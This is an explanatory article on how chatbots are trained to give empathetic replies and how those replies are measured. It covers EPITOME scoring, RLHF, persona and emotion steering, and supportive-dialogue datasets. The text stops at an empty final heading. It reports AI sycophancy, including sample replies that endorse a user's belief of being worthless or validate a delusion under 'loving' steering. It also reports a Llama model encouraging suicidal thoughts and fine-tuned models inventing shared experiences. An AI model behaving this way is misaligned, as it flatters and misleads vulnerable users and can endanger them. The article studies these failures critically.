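# Empathetic and compassionate chatbot replies: how models are trained to give them and how people receive them

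## What is an empathetic reply from a chatbot?

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous collections of human writing to produce text. People mostly use chatbots for work, study and errands, but they also write to them about grief, break-ups and lost jobs. Most chatbots answer these messages with sympathy. They name the user's feeling, call it understandable and offer support, often before giving any practical help.

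Researchers disagree about whether such words count as empathy when there is no feeling behind them. They also ask whether training a model to produce sympathetic replies makes it less likely to tell a user something unwelcome. Discussing either question first requires defining some terms and knowing roughly how often the situation comes up.

### How often users bring personal troubles

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 6% of these, a person asked what they should do in their own life. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these requests, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. A question about a pension or a job offer need not involve any distress, so 6% is a loose upper bound on the share of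 conversations in which a distressed person asks for such guidance.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classified 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations as "affective", meaning personal exchanges driven by an emotional or psychological need. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. The company's higher figure of 6% a year later is not evidence of growth, because it also includes legal and financial questions.

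The figure for ChatGPT is higher. Users seek life advice in about 15% of conversations, and nearly half of those requests are about relationships and other interpersonal problems, according to an internal document that an OpenAI employee gave the New York Times (Faisal, 2026, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*). *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (Sky TG24, 2026) reports the same numbers. Life advice is again a broad category. The man at the center of the Times story, for example, has chatbots polish his dating profile.

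OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap somewhat, and OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially. Because such cases are rare, even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

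Surveys give much larger numbers because they count people instead of conversations, so someone who asks a chatbot for comfort once and for recipes a hundred times still counts as having sought support. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half.

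### Sharing, understanding and caring

Psychologists usually divide empathy into components, and Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) name three in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Experience sharing means feeling some of what the other person feels. Perspective taking means working out what that person thinks and feels. Empathic concern, which they also call compassion, means responding emotionally to someone's suffering and wanting to reduce it.

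A text can show understanding, concern and shared feeling to different degrees. Understanding shows most clearly, because the reader can check whether the reply describes the situation correctly. Concern can appear as kind words and offers of help, but the reader can't see the wish behind them. A chatbot can also claim to share a feeling by writing "I feel sick reading this", but on the usual view of these systems that sentence is false.

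Scholars disagree about whether a chatbot's empathy can be "real". Wenger and colleagues hold that AI has no emotional experience, so it can neither share a feeling nor have a genuine motive to relieve one. Its expressions of empathy are in that sense fake, and some critics call them deceptive. This objection does not apply to perspective taking. Other scholars reply that the distinction between fake and true empathy matters little as long as the recipient ends up feeling heard and comforted. They see some advantages in a machine, since it does not tire and is available to people who have nobody else to ask. The two camps are mostly answering different questions, one about the giver and one about the receiver, so someone could accept both that the chatbot feels nothing and that it comforts its user.

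Researchers can study empathy in replies without knowing what the writer felt. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, measure *expressed* empathy, meaning what the words communicate. They acknowledge that it may differ from the empathy a distressed reader perceives. They chose it partly because asking people in distress to rate the replies they receive carries ethical risks.

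### Compassion, warmth, validation and sycophancy

In everyday speech, people use "empathy", "compassion" and related words interchangeably. Compassion is the caring component of empathy, and when applied to a chatbot, the word can describe only what the reply expresses. Wenger and colleagues had research assistants and ChatGPT each write two kinds of reply to the same sad scenarios. The compassionate replies expressed warm feelings of concern, while the empathetic replies shared in the person's experience.

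Warmth is broader than empathy. A cheerful note about a new puppy is warm but not empathetic, because it addresses no feeling. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent, and scores it by how closely the wording resembles the way people write in friendly rather than distant relationships.

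Validation means telling someone that their feeling makes sense, which does not require agreeing with the belief that produced it. OpenAI published a sample reply for an extreme case, in which a user is terrified that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply takes the fear seriously but also says, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts."

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, for instance by affirming a false belief or a one-sided account. Anthropic gives the example of a model that agrees that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only the user's side. Sycophancy can sound nearly identical to validation. A chatbot that replies "Of course you're hurt" is accepting the user's feeling, but if it replies "Of course he did it on purpose", it is accepting a claim about someone who isn't in the conversation.

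### The moves in a reply

An empathetic reply is a sequence of recognisable moves. Common ones are naming the emotion, validating it, asking about it, reassuring the user, giving advice, and pointing the user towards other people who can help. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer list of ten, which adds moves such as paraphrasing the user's story, reappraisal (helping someone change a belief) and self-disclosure (mentioning a similar experience).

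They used that list to label replies to support-seeking posts on Reddit, some written by people and some by six language models, including GPT-4o. A typical model reply opens by paraphrasing and validating, then gives advice or information, and then alternates practical help with further comfort. In the first of two studies, this template fitted 83–90% of model replies and 40% of replies by human writers with a background in psychology. In the second, which used newer models and ordinary Reddit commenters, it fitted 60–83% of model replies and 6% of the commenters' replies. The models in the first study rarely asked the user questions, doing so in about 1% to 11% of their replies, depending on the model.

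EPITOME, an older and simpler tool, is handier for scoring replies. Sharma and colleagues built it with the help of clinical psychologists to code empathy in written peer support. It rates three aspects of empathy, each as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). The examples below are replies to someone who wrote that they were about to have an anxiety attack.

| What the coder looks for | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
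|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction: the writer expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation: the writer shows an understanding of the feeling or experience | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration: the writer asks about feelings the person has not stated | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

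In every row, strong replies use more specific wording than weak ones. Eight trained annotators applied the scheme to 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from Reddit and TalkLife, a peer-support network. Their agreement averaged 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is good for a subject this hard to define. The human supporters were not very empathetic by this measure. Only 6% of their replies contained a strong emotional reaction, 26% a strong interpretation and 15% a strong exploration.

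The scheme gives no credit for advice or facts, so a reply that offers nothing else scores zero throughout. Gueorguieva and colleagues disagree, at least implicitly. They count advice as empathic concern, because working out what might help someone shows care. Both positions are reasonable, but a study's choice between them determines whether a brisk, useful answer counts as caring.

### One message, three replies

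Suppose a user writes: "They fired me this morning after eleven years. I'm worthless."

A cold reply might be: "Apply for unemployment benefits this week. Ask your former employer to confirm your final pay in writing. Then update your résumé." Every sentence is sensible advice, but the reply scores 0 on all three parts of EPITOME and doesn't address the user's belief about themselves.

A warm and candid reply uses more moves. The right-hand column applies the EPITOME definitions to each sentence.

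| Sentence | Move | EPITOME |
|---|---|---|
| "Losing your job after eleven years sounds frightening and humiliating." | Names the emotion | Interpretation, strong |
| "Anyone would feel crushed today." | Validates the feeling | Interpretation, strong |
| "I don't know why they let you go, but losing a job doesn't make a person worthless." | Challenges the belief | No score |
| "It will get easier than it is today." | Reassures | Emotional reaction, weak |
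| "Are you dreading telling your family?" | Explores with a question | Exploration, strong |
| "Apply for unemployment benefits this week." | Advises | No score |
| "And please call a friend tonight." | Points to other people | No score |

The reply is candid in its third sentence, which rejects the belief without inventing a flattering story about the dismissal, since the employer may have had a good reason.

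If that sentence were replaced with "You know yourself best, and if you say you're worthless, I believe you," and the others stayed the same, the reply would still name the emotion, validate, reassure and explore. But it would also endorse the user's belief, which is a very harmful form of sycophancy. A more flattering version, "your manager obviously had it in for you", would have the same fault and probably please the user more.

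On EPITOME, the two warm replies both score 1 for emotional reaction, 2 for interpretation and 2 for exploration. The scheme measures whether a reply expresses empathy, not whether what it tells the user is true. Automated scoring may miss even more. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a finding that models which predict empathy scores tend not to use the message that the reply answers. EPITOME also counts an emotional reaction as strong only if the writer states an emotion of their own, so a chatbot can get the top score only by claiming to feel something.

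### How a model comes to write one reply and not another

Developers shape a chatbot's replies in several stages, the longest of which is pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next word in a vast quantity of text, and after each prediction the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely. For example, it learns to predict "loss" after "I'm so sorry for your". In this way it learns how people console each other, and also how they flatter, scold and change the subject. A model that has only been pretrained is not yet a chatbot, and it might respond to the message about the lost job by continuing the user's story.

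Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to answer messages. Developers collect example messages with good replies, and the model trains on them in the same word-by-word way until it imitates their style. A model trained on replies like the cold one above will tend to be brisk, while one trained on replies that open by naming a feeling will tend to open that way too. Ibrahim and colleagues used this method to make their warm models. They took real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the replies in warmer language and fine-tuned five models on the result.

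Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains a chatbot on scores for its own replies instead of on examples to imitate. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a separate program that scores replies by predicting which ones people would prefer. The chatbot then produces replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This reinforces whatever raters like, including things they like without noticing. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of the method, attributes sycophancy partly to this effect, because a reply looks more helpful when it assumes that the user is right. Developers can also have a model judge the replies. To reduce sycophancy in relationship advice, Anthropic had Claude write pairs of replies to invented scenarios and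 had a separate copy of Claude grade them against the company's written principles.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation starts, such as "acknowledge the user's feelings before giving advice". It requires no training, so a company can rewrite it in an afternoon, and two services that run on the same model can sound quite different. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) notes that companies' exact practices vary and remain opaque. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a sympathetic reply comes from the pretraining text, the example replies, the raters or the system prompt.

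## Why do chatbots sound empathetic by default?

General-purpose chatbots answer distress with sympathy even when nothing in the prompt asks for it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from someone whose boss had fired them that day after fifteen years, which ended, "What do you think?" The reply began, "That's a rough situation, especially after 15 years," then moved on to practical thoughts.

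Chatbots probably sound empathetic by default partly because their pretraining text includes supportive exchanges, human raters reward warm replies, and training gives the model a caring character.

### Consolation in the pretraining text

A model predicts text better if it tracks how the people in the text feel, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a friend who has just heard bad news writes differently from a clerk. Pretraining thus gives a model the ability to console, but it is harder to show that pretraining also makes the model console by default. Some evidence comes from base models, which have only been pretrained.

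Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied two finished chatbots, versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. In each they found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes the chatbot's normal manner from the characters it can play, such as a pirate or a ghost. They then strengthened this pattern in the corresponding base models and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". The stronger the pattern, the more often the completions described therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and used words like "friendly" and "kind". The base models therefore already linked the assistant's manner with kind, helpful people. However, the experiment tested how the models described themselves, not how they answered someone in distress.

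Sofroniew and colleagues gave the base and finished versions of Claude a message from a user who said they had stopped talking to most people because only the chatbot understood them. In both versions, internal patterns associated with "empathetic" and "loving" were highly active just before the reply. The base model answered, "I understand how meaningful our connection is to you," and gently brought up the user's isolation. But in reply to another prompt, it called itself an AI assistant created by Anthropic, so its pretraining text had evidently included material about chatbots. Some of its sympathy may therefore come from earlier chatbots' replies.

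Pretraining text also contains many styles of comfort that chatbots don't use. In the second study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, 68% of the Reddit comments mentioned a similar experience of the commenter's own. In their first study, 17% of replies by writers with a background in psychology did so, and none of the model replies did. The models' mix of moves was very similar to that of the psychology-trained writers and quite unlike that of the commenters. Later training may have selected this more professional style. The prompt may also have encouraged it, because the researchers told the models to act as peer supporters and write an empathic response.

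### What human raters reward

A common explanation is that raters prefer warm replies and reinforcement learning trains chatbots to give the kind of replies raters prefer. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

The closest measurement is of agreement, which differs from warmth because a reply can disagree kindly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public collections of human choices between chatbot replies. An automated grader rated each reply on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly validating it. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which people preferred the more validating reply minus the share in which they preferred the less validating one.

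| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Correct factual claims | Wrong moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for validating replies is weak. In all three collections, the two replies being compared most often validated the user equally. The preference was often strongest when the user was right. The worrying exception is Chatbot Arena, whose users clearly favoured replies that endorsed mistaken moral or interpersonal claims. The preference was also stronger when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement.

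Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these choices, so their study does not show how much training would amplify such a preference. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* that rewarding user satisfaction can favour rapport over correction, but they do not measure this effect. The idea that raters made chatbots warm is therefore still a conjecture, though a reasonable one.

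### The character of an assistant

Developers also choose a character for the chatbot. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how the company did this for Claude 3. Its researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person, including one that began, "I want to have a warm relationship with the humans I interact with." That trait included the caveat that Claude cannot develop deep or lasting feelings for people. Another trait was telling the truth even when people would rather hear something else.

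Claude then wrote messages that would bring out each trait, produced several replies to each message and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the character. Anthropic trained a preference model on these rankings and used it to train Claude. The procedure needs no counselling transcripts or human ratings, although researchers checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour. This is a clear way a model could acquire a warm style. But Anthropic published no comparison of replies to distressed users with and without the training, so the size of the effect is unknown.

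The effect of training a chatbot for a trait depends a lot on how the judging model interprets that trait. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring guides for twenty values, including empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The guide for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views". They then trained a small Llama model with each guide, and again with a guide favouring the opposite value. The model agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of test cases after training on the values and in 36.9% after training on their opposites. For supportiveness, the gap was about six points. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Training for a kind trait therefore doesn't have to make a model more sycophantic, though a carelessly written guide can have that effect.

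Training the character can make a model less effusive. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's later training strengthened patterns linked to reflective and gloomy emotions and weakened patterns linked to playful and enthusiastic ones. In reply to the isolated user from the earlier example, the base model wrote of keeping up their "special connection", while the finished model wrote, "I need to be honest with you," and called the isolation a warning sign.

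### Finding and using a direction inside a model

The experiments with internal patterns examine a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes each word or part of a word. Similar ideas tend to shift these numbers in similar ways, so researchers can look for a "direction", meaning a consistent shift that accompanies one emotion or trait.

To find the direction for "loving" in Claude's activations, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt loving, without using the word or its direct synonyms. They ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations. They did the same for 170 other emotion words, then subtracted the average across all emotions from each emotion's average, which removes whatever emotional stories have in common. They also filtered out patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral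 conversations.

A made-up example with only two numbers shows the arithmetic. If the loving stories average (5, 2) and the stories for all emotions average (3, 2), the direction for "loving" is (2, 0). Researchers can measure how strongly the direction is present in a new text, or they can add it while the model writes, which they call steering:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

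Steering with a positive strength pushes the model towards the emotion, and a negative strength pushes it away. Steering requires no retraining, and the model returns to normal once the researchers stop.

The same idea works for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the "persona vectors" that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. An automated procedure turns a plain description of a trait into two contrasting groups of activations, and the persona vector is the difference between their averages. Developers can use it to monitor a trait, or subtract it to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced by accident. Lu and colleagues cite the same work as showing that later training can move a model's character along such directions, often in unexpected ways. This may explain how training for one quality changes another.

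The character that produces sympathetic replies can weaken in the conversations where users most need it. Lu and colleagues monitored long conversations with simulated users, using the direction they had identified for the assistant's normal manner. Three models stayed close to that manner when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations. Messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability were among the causes. In one case, a Llama model ended up encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts. Limiting how far the activations could move from their usual range reduced such harm.

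### What happens in Claude when a user is sad

Sofroniew and colleagues measured Claude's activations immediately before it began to reply. Messages about loss or threat, such as one from a user whose dog had died that morning, increased activation along the directions for "sad" and "afraid". The "loving" direction was active for all twelve emotional messages, including the happy ones. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Anthropic's plain-language summary of the study, reports that when a user writes, "Everything is just terrible right now," the "loving" direction becomes active before the sympathetic reply and stays active while Claude writes it.

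A further test used eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply would express. In all eight, activity along the "loving" direction rose between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Across the emotions, activity during the reply correlated more strongly with activity at the start of the reply (0.87, where 1 is perfect) than with activity at the end of the user's message (0.59). So the directions seem to reflect the tone of the coming reply more than the user's mood. But "loving" also rose for messages about a boring sales report and ancient honey, so it may represent a general friendliness that Claude brings to most conversations rather than a specific response to suffering.

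Steering shows that these directions affect what Claude writes. One test message came from a user who believed that their paintings predicted disasters and was now afraid to paint. Without steering, Claude suggested coincidence and selective memory, proposed a way to test the belief, and said that the fear was real and worth addressing. With the "loving" direction added at a tenth of the typical size of the activations, Claude called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to paint scenes of hope. Subtracting the same amount made it reject the belief more bluntly than usual. Subtracting "calm" instead produced a profane, panicky reply that ordered the user to see a psychiatrist at once.

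The same pattern held across the sycophancy test, where adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher. This is direct evidence that positive emotion and sycophancy are linked inside one model, and it may help explain the errors researchers have found in models trained for warmth. But it does not prove that positive emotion must come with sycophancy. The unsteered reply about the paintings was both considerate and candid, and Sofroniew and colleagues suggest training models to give honest pushback with warmth.

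These findings don't show that Claude feels love or sadness. The researchers built the directions from stories about invented characters, and the same directions become active when the model processes the emotions of a user or of someone in a novel. The directions mostly track emotion in the current passage, and the researchers found no convincing sign of a lasting emotional state that belonged to one speaker. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor whose idea of a character's emotions shapes the performance. It calls these effects on behaviour "functional emotions" and leaves open whether the model experiences anything.

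### Why the replies follow a formula

Most of the model replies that Gueorguieva and colleagues studied follow one template. They represented the moves in each reply as a string of letters, such as P for paraphrasing, V for validation and A for advice, and searched the strings for common patterns. The template's opening, up to and including the first stretch of advice or information, fitted 62–92% of model replies across the two studies, 61% of replies by the psychology-trained writers and 12% of Reddit comments. When the full template fitted a model's reply, it covered 81–92% of the reply's moves.

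The models offered comfort more consistently than practical help. In the second study, at least 95% of each model's replies paraphrased the user and at least 89% validated a feeling. Advice appeared in 89–99% of replies from the older models but 55–81% from the newer ones, although the two groups answered different posts. All six models predate the current generation, which may behave differently.

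The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between models and people. The researchers based the template partly on how model replies tended to begin, so it was likely to fit models better. They also gave every model the same instruction, while the Reddit commenters wrote whatever they liked. Even so, the template fitted models from three developers, and it still fitted most replies from newer models to new posts.

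The study counts moves rather than exact phrases, so it doesn't measure how often a model writes "I'm so sorry to hear that". It cites other work showing that language models overuse certain words and sentence structures in general. It attributes the sameness to models compressing their training text and reproducing its common patterns, but doesn't test this. Other causes are plausible too. Paraphrasing and validation suit almost any sad message and require no knowledge of the person, and reinforcement learning can reward a safe, generic reply. A chatbot also has no past of its own, so it can't offer the personal stories that make human comfort varied.

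A user may not notice the formula at first, because the paraphrase changes with every message. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect it to become obvious after several conversations. They also link the formula to sycophancy, because a model that responds the same way to every situation will sometimes validate a user whose account it should have questioned.

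## How are models taught from examples of supportive conversation?

Researchers who want a more empathetic chatbot usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. They collect conversations in which one person describes a problem and another responds well, then label the responses or rewrite them to bring out the qualities they want. They train the model to imitate these replies and test it on conversations held back from training. The training step varies little between projects, so the result depends mostly on whose replies the model imitates.

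### Two datasets from crowd workers

Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) introduced EmpatheticDialogues, a set of 24,850 short conversations, in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*. They hired 810 US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. One worker picked an emotion word, such as "proud" or "afraid", and described a time they had felt that way. The first worker then told the story to a second, who saw neither the word nor the description and had to infer the feeling from the conversation. The conversations cover 32 emotions in roughly equal numbers and average just over four messages each. In one labelled "afraid", the speaker mentions strange noises around the house at night, and the listener answers, "oh no! That's scary! What do you think it is?"

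The researchers fine-tuned a model that had been trained on 1.7 billion Reddit conversations. When a user said that someone had come to their door with a gun, the original model replied, "I'm not sure if you're joking or not." The fine-tuned model replied, "Oh no! What did you do?" Human raters' average score for empathy rose from 2.31 to 3.25 out of 5, compared with 4.19 for the human listeners. Fine-tuning took about an hour on a single graphics processor.

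In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) argued that support involves exploring the problem and helping the person cope, as well as acknowledging their feelings. Their dataset, ESConv, contains conversations of about 30 messages, and every supporter message has one of eight labels. Seven name strategies: questions, restatement, reflection of feelings, self-disclosure, affirmation and reassurance, suggestions, and information. The eighth covers everything else, such as pleasantries. The strategies belong to three stages (exploration, comforting and action), which supporters could reorder as needed.

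Of 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, 425 passed the training. Supporters chose a strategy before writing each message. Help-seekers rated the intensity of their emotion from 1 to 5 before and after the chat, and scored the supporter's helpfulness during it. The researchers collected 2,472 conversations and kept 1,053. The version that later studies use has 1,300.

In one conversation, a student was anxious because their school had closed without warning during the pandemic. The table shows some of the supporter's messages.

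| Supporter's message | Label |
|---|---|
| "May I ask why you are feeling frustrated?" | Question |
| "That is really upsetting and stressful." | Affirmation and reassurance |
| "I know I would have been really frustrated if that happened to me." | Self-disclosure |
| "I can see how that would make you frustrated." | Restatement |
| "Have you thought about talking to your parents or a close friend about this?" | Suggestion |

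The student's rating fell from 5 to 2. The fourth message could equally be labelled a reflection of feelings, so the labels overlap somewhat. Across the dataset, the average rating fell from 4.04 to 2.14, but the drop overstates how well the supporters did, because the researchers' filter favoured conversations in which the help-seeker improved.

Liu and colleagues put a strategy label before each reply, so the model learned to choose a strategy and then write a message to match. They fine-tuned BlenderBot, an early chatbot, this way and had crowd workers chat with different versions. In 100 comparisons, the workers preferred the fine-tuned model overall 73 times and the original 20 times. The labels themselves helped less, with the model beating a version trained on the same conversations without labels by 51 to 34.

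ESConv also omits "challenging", a skill in the counselling theory behind it, which means pointing out contradictions or irrational beliefs that the person hasn't noticed or doesn't want to change. The researchers dropped it because it usually takes professional experience. That was a sensible precaution with crowd workers, but it means that a model trained on ESConv is given many examples of reassurance and no labelled examples of kindly telling someone they are wrong.

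### Who writes the examples now

Counselling transcripts are private and crowdsourced conversations are expensive, so researchers increasingly use stronger models to write the training data. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) describes one set, ServeForEmo, of about 3,700 conversations. One model plays the person seeking help, a second picks a support strategy, and a third writes the reply.

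*Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to play the user, the supporter and a grader. It based the simulated users on 671 real profiles from a personality forum, and the supporter could revise each reply up to five times to satisfy the grader. This produced 22,080 conversations. Fine-tuning on them raised the empathy score that GPT-5 mini gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 2.59 to 3.74. A later stage of reinforcement learning added only 0.05. Human annotators had corrected the test conversations, but these came from the same process as the training data, so the test probably favoured models trained on that data.

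Clinicians also write training examples. *Advancing Conversational Psychotherapy* (2024) describes CounselChat, a set of 2,775 question-and-answer pairs in which 433 licensed therapists answered 940 questions from the public. The therapy chatbot Therabot learned from dialogues written by experts, and OpenAI has had clinicians write sample replies. These examples carry more professional authority but are scarce. CounselChat's answers are single replies, so a model can't learn from them how to respond when the first attempt at comfort fails.

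A newer approach trains the model to write out its reasoning before it replies. In *Empathy-R1*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to answer long Chinese posts about personal troubles. It first writes notes on the user's emotions and situation, the causes and beliefs behind them, what the user wants, and how to respond. For the training data, another model wrote notes to fit existing human answers, and a psychology professional reviewed them. These notes therefore give a plausible rationale for each answer but don't record what its writer was thinking.

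There were only 200 of these examples, and fine-tuning on them alone slightly lowered the model's scores on automatic measures, most of which compare its wording with human answers. Yao and colleagues think the fine-tuning made the replies rigid. They then added reinforcement learning and asked twenty members of the public to rank replies from six models. The full system came first 44.3% of the time, and the runner-up, the model it was trained from, 16.3%. Here, imitating examples mainly taught the model a format, whereas in Kardia-R1 it produced nearly all of the gain, perhaps partly because the amounts of data differed.

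### Training on better and worse replies

A model that only imitates good replies never sees a bad one. Preference-pair training gives it two replies to the same message and teaches it to favour one. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For each pair, training tries to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(better) / p₀(better) ) − log( p(worse) / p₀(worse) ) ] )

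- p(better) and p(worse) are the probabilities that the model currently gives to the two replies, given the conversation so far.
- p₀ is the same probability in a frozen copy of the model from before this training, so each fraction measures how much more or less likely a reply has become.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Here that value is the model's implied probability that the better reply really is better.
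- β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. A larger β keeps it closer.

At the start of training, both fractions equal 1, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, then with β at 0.5, σ gives 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41.

The formula doesn't define empathy, so what a model learns about empathy depends on how researchers choose the pairs. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, collected 26,483 messages from people describing their problems and had four models from a pool of twenty answer each one. GPT-4o scored the replies on seven principles, including empathy, clarity and support for the client's autonomy. The researchers paired replies whose average scores differed by at least one point, which gave 34,329 pairs for training. Two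 psychotherapists checked 200 pairs, and one agreed with GPT-4o's choice in 184 cases and the other in 170.

The table shows how often GPT-4o judged replies from Llama3-8B, a small open model, to be better than its own. In the repeated rounds, Llama3-8B wrote new replies, and a reward model picked the best and worst of them to form new pairs.

| Training | No length limit | Similar length to GPT-4o's replies |
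|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| DPO on the original pairs | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| DPO in repeated rounds | 87.0% | 77.0% |

The gain is large, and the therapists also preferred the final model to GPT-4o overall. Part of the gain came from longer replies, since every win rate is lower when length is controlled for. None of the seven principles covers whether a reply is true or corrects a mistaken belief, so we can infer little about candour from these win rates. Zhang and colleagues intend the replies as drafts for therapists to review before a client sees them.

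Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models*, built pairs of better and worse replies from 2,000 situations in EmpatheticDialogues. People had rated a human reply and four models' replies to each situation on a three-point scale. Where the human reply scored 1 or 2 and a model's scored 3, the model's reply was used as the better one. In one situation, a bag split and someone's tacos fell on the ground. The human reply, which began "NOT THE TACOS!!!!" and went on to sympathise, scored 1. GPT-4's reply, which began "I'm really sorry to hear about your tacos", scored 3. Mixtral's reply also scored 3, though it included the claim "I've been there too." Pairs like these teach a model to prefer formulaic sympathy to friendly joking, and they don't discourage it from inventing experiences.

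Other researchers construct the pairs by editing. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) treats a doctor's original answer as the worse reply and a more soothing rewrite as the better one. Ibrahim and colleagues also rewrote replies to be warmer, but used them only as examples to imitate. *StageWell* (2026), a Chinese dataset, pairs a flawed model reply with a version that fixes the specific flaw. Its paired replies differ in fewer ways, so they should show more clearly what makes one better.

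### Tone is easier to teach than judgement

A supporter has to decide when to comfort, when to ask and when to advise. A model may learn little of this from examples, as one conversation that Liu and colleagues present as a success suggests. A user worried about a friend's heavy drinking considers breaking off contact for a while. The fine-tuned model replies, "I think it's a great idea!" and later claims to have been in the same situation. The user says they feel better, but the model had almost no information about the friendship, and its training rewarded matching a supporter's words rather than giving wise advice.

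Training a model on preference pairs, each containing a better and a worse reply, can teach it to avoid one mistake but make it more prone to the opposite one. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) studied motivational interviewing, a counselling style for people who are unsure about changing a habit such as drinking. When a client argues against change, the counsellor should accept the client's position while keeping the subject open, and can fail by arguing or by giving in. The researchers trained three small models on pairs in which the worse reply was confrontational. All three became less likely to keep the conversation on the client's goal, and only two became better at respecting the client's position. Training against giving in had no effect, because the models rarely gave in to begin with. The experiment was small, with training data drawn from 298 moments of client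 resistance in a collection of 133 counselling transcripts.

In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared eight collections of synthetic conversations with ESConv. No strategy accounts for more than 24% of supporter messages in ESConv, but two strategies dominate every synthetic collection. In one collection, questions and suggestions make up 94% of supporter messages. The simulated clients often recover by the end, but their emotions depend less than those in ESConv on what the counsellor has just said. A model trained on such data could learn that people feel better after a while without learning what helped them, though Gong and colleagues did not train a chatbot to test this. The synthetic counsellors also almost never describe experiences of their own, which may be an advantage because a chatbot could only invent them.

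ESConv is also an imperfect standard. Its help-seekers were paid crowd workers, although about three-quarters described a current problem, so much of the distress was probably real. The researchers discarded unfinished conversations and those with fewer than 16 messages. The data therefore excludes anyone who felt misunderstood and left after the third message, so a model trained on it can't learn from that failure.

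Norms for comforting people also vary between cultures, and EmpatheticDialogues came entirely from workers in the United States. Researchers in China have built their own collections, including the one used for Empathy-R1, which has 40,959 questions and 168,470 human replies. These studies don't test whether a style learned in one country comforts people in another. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o more often rejected replies from models built in non-English-speaking countries. They suggest that those developers put less effort into counselling in English, but GPT-4o may also favour the conventions of English-language counselling.

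### What a system prompt achieves alone

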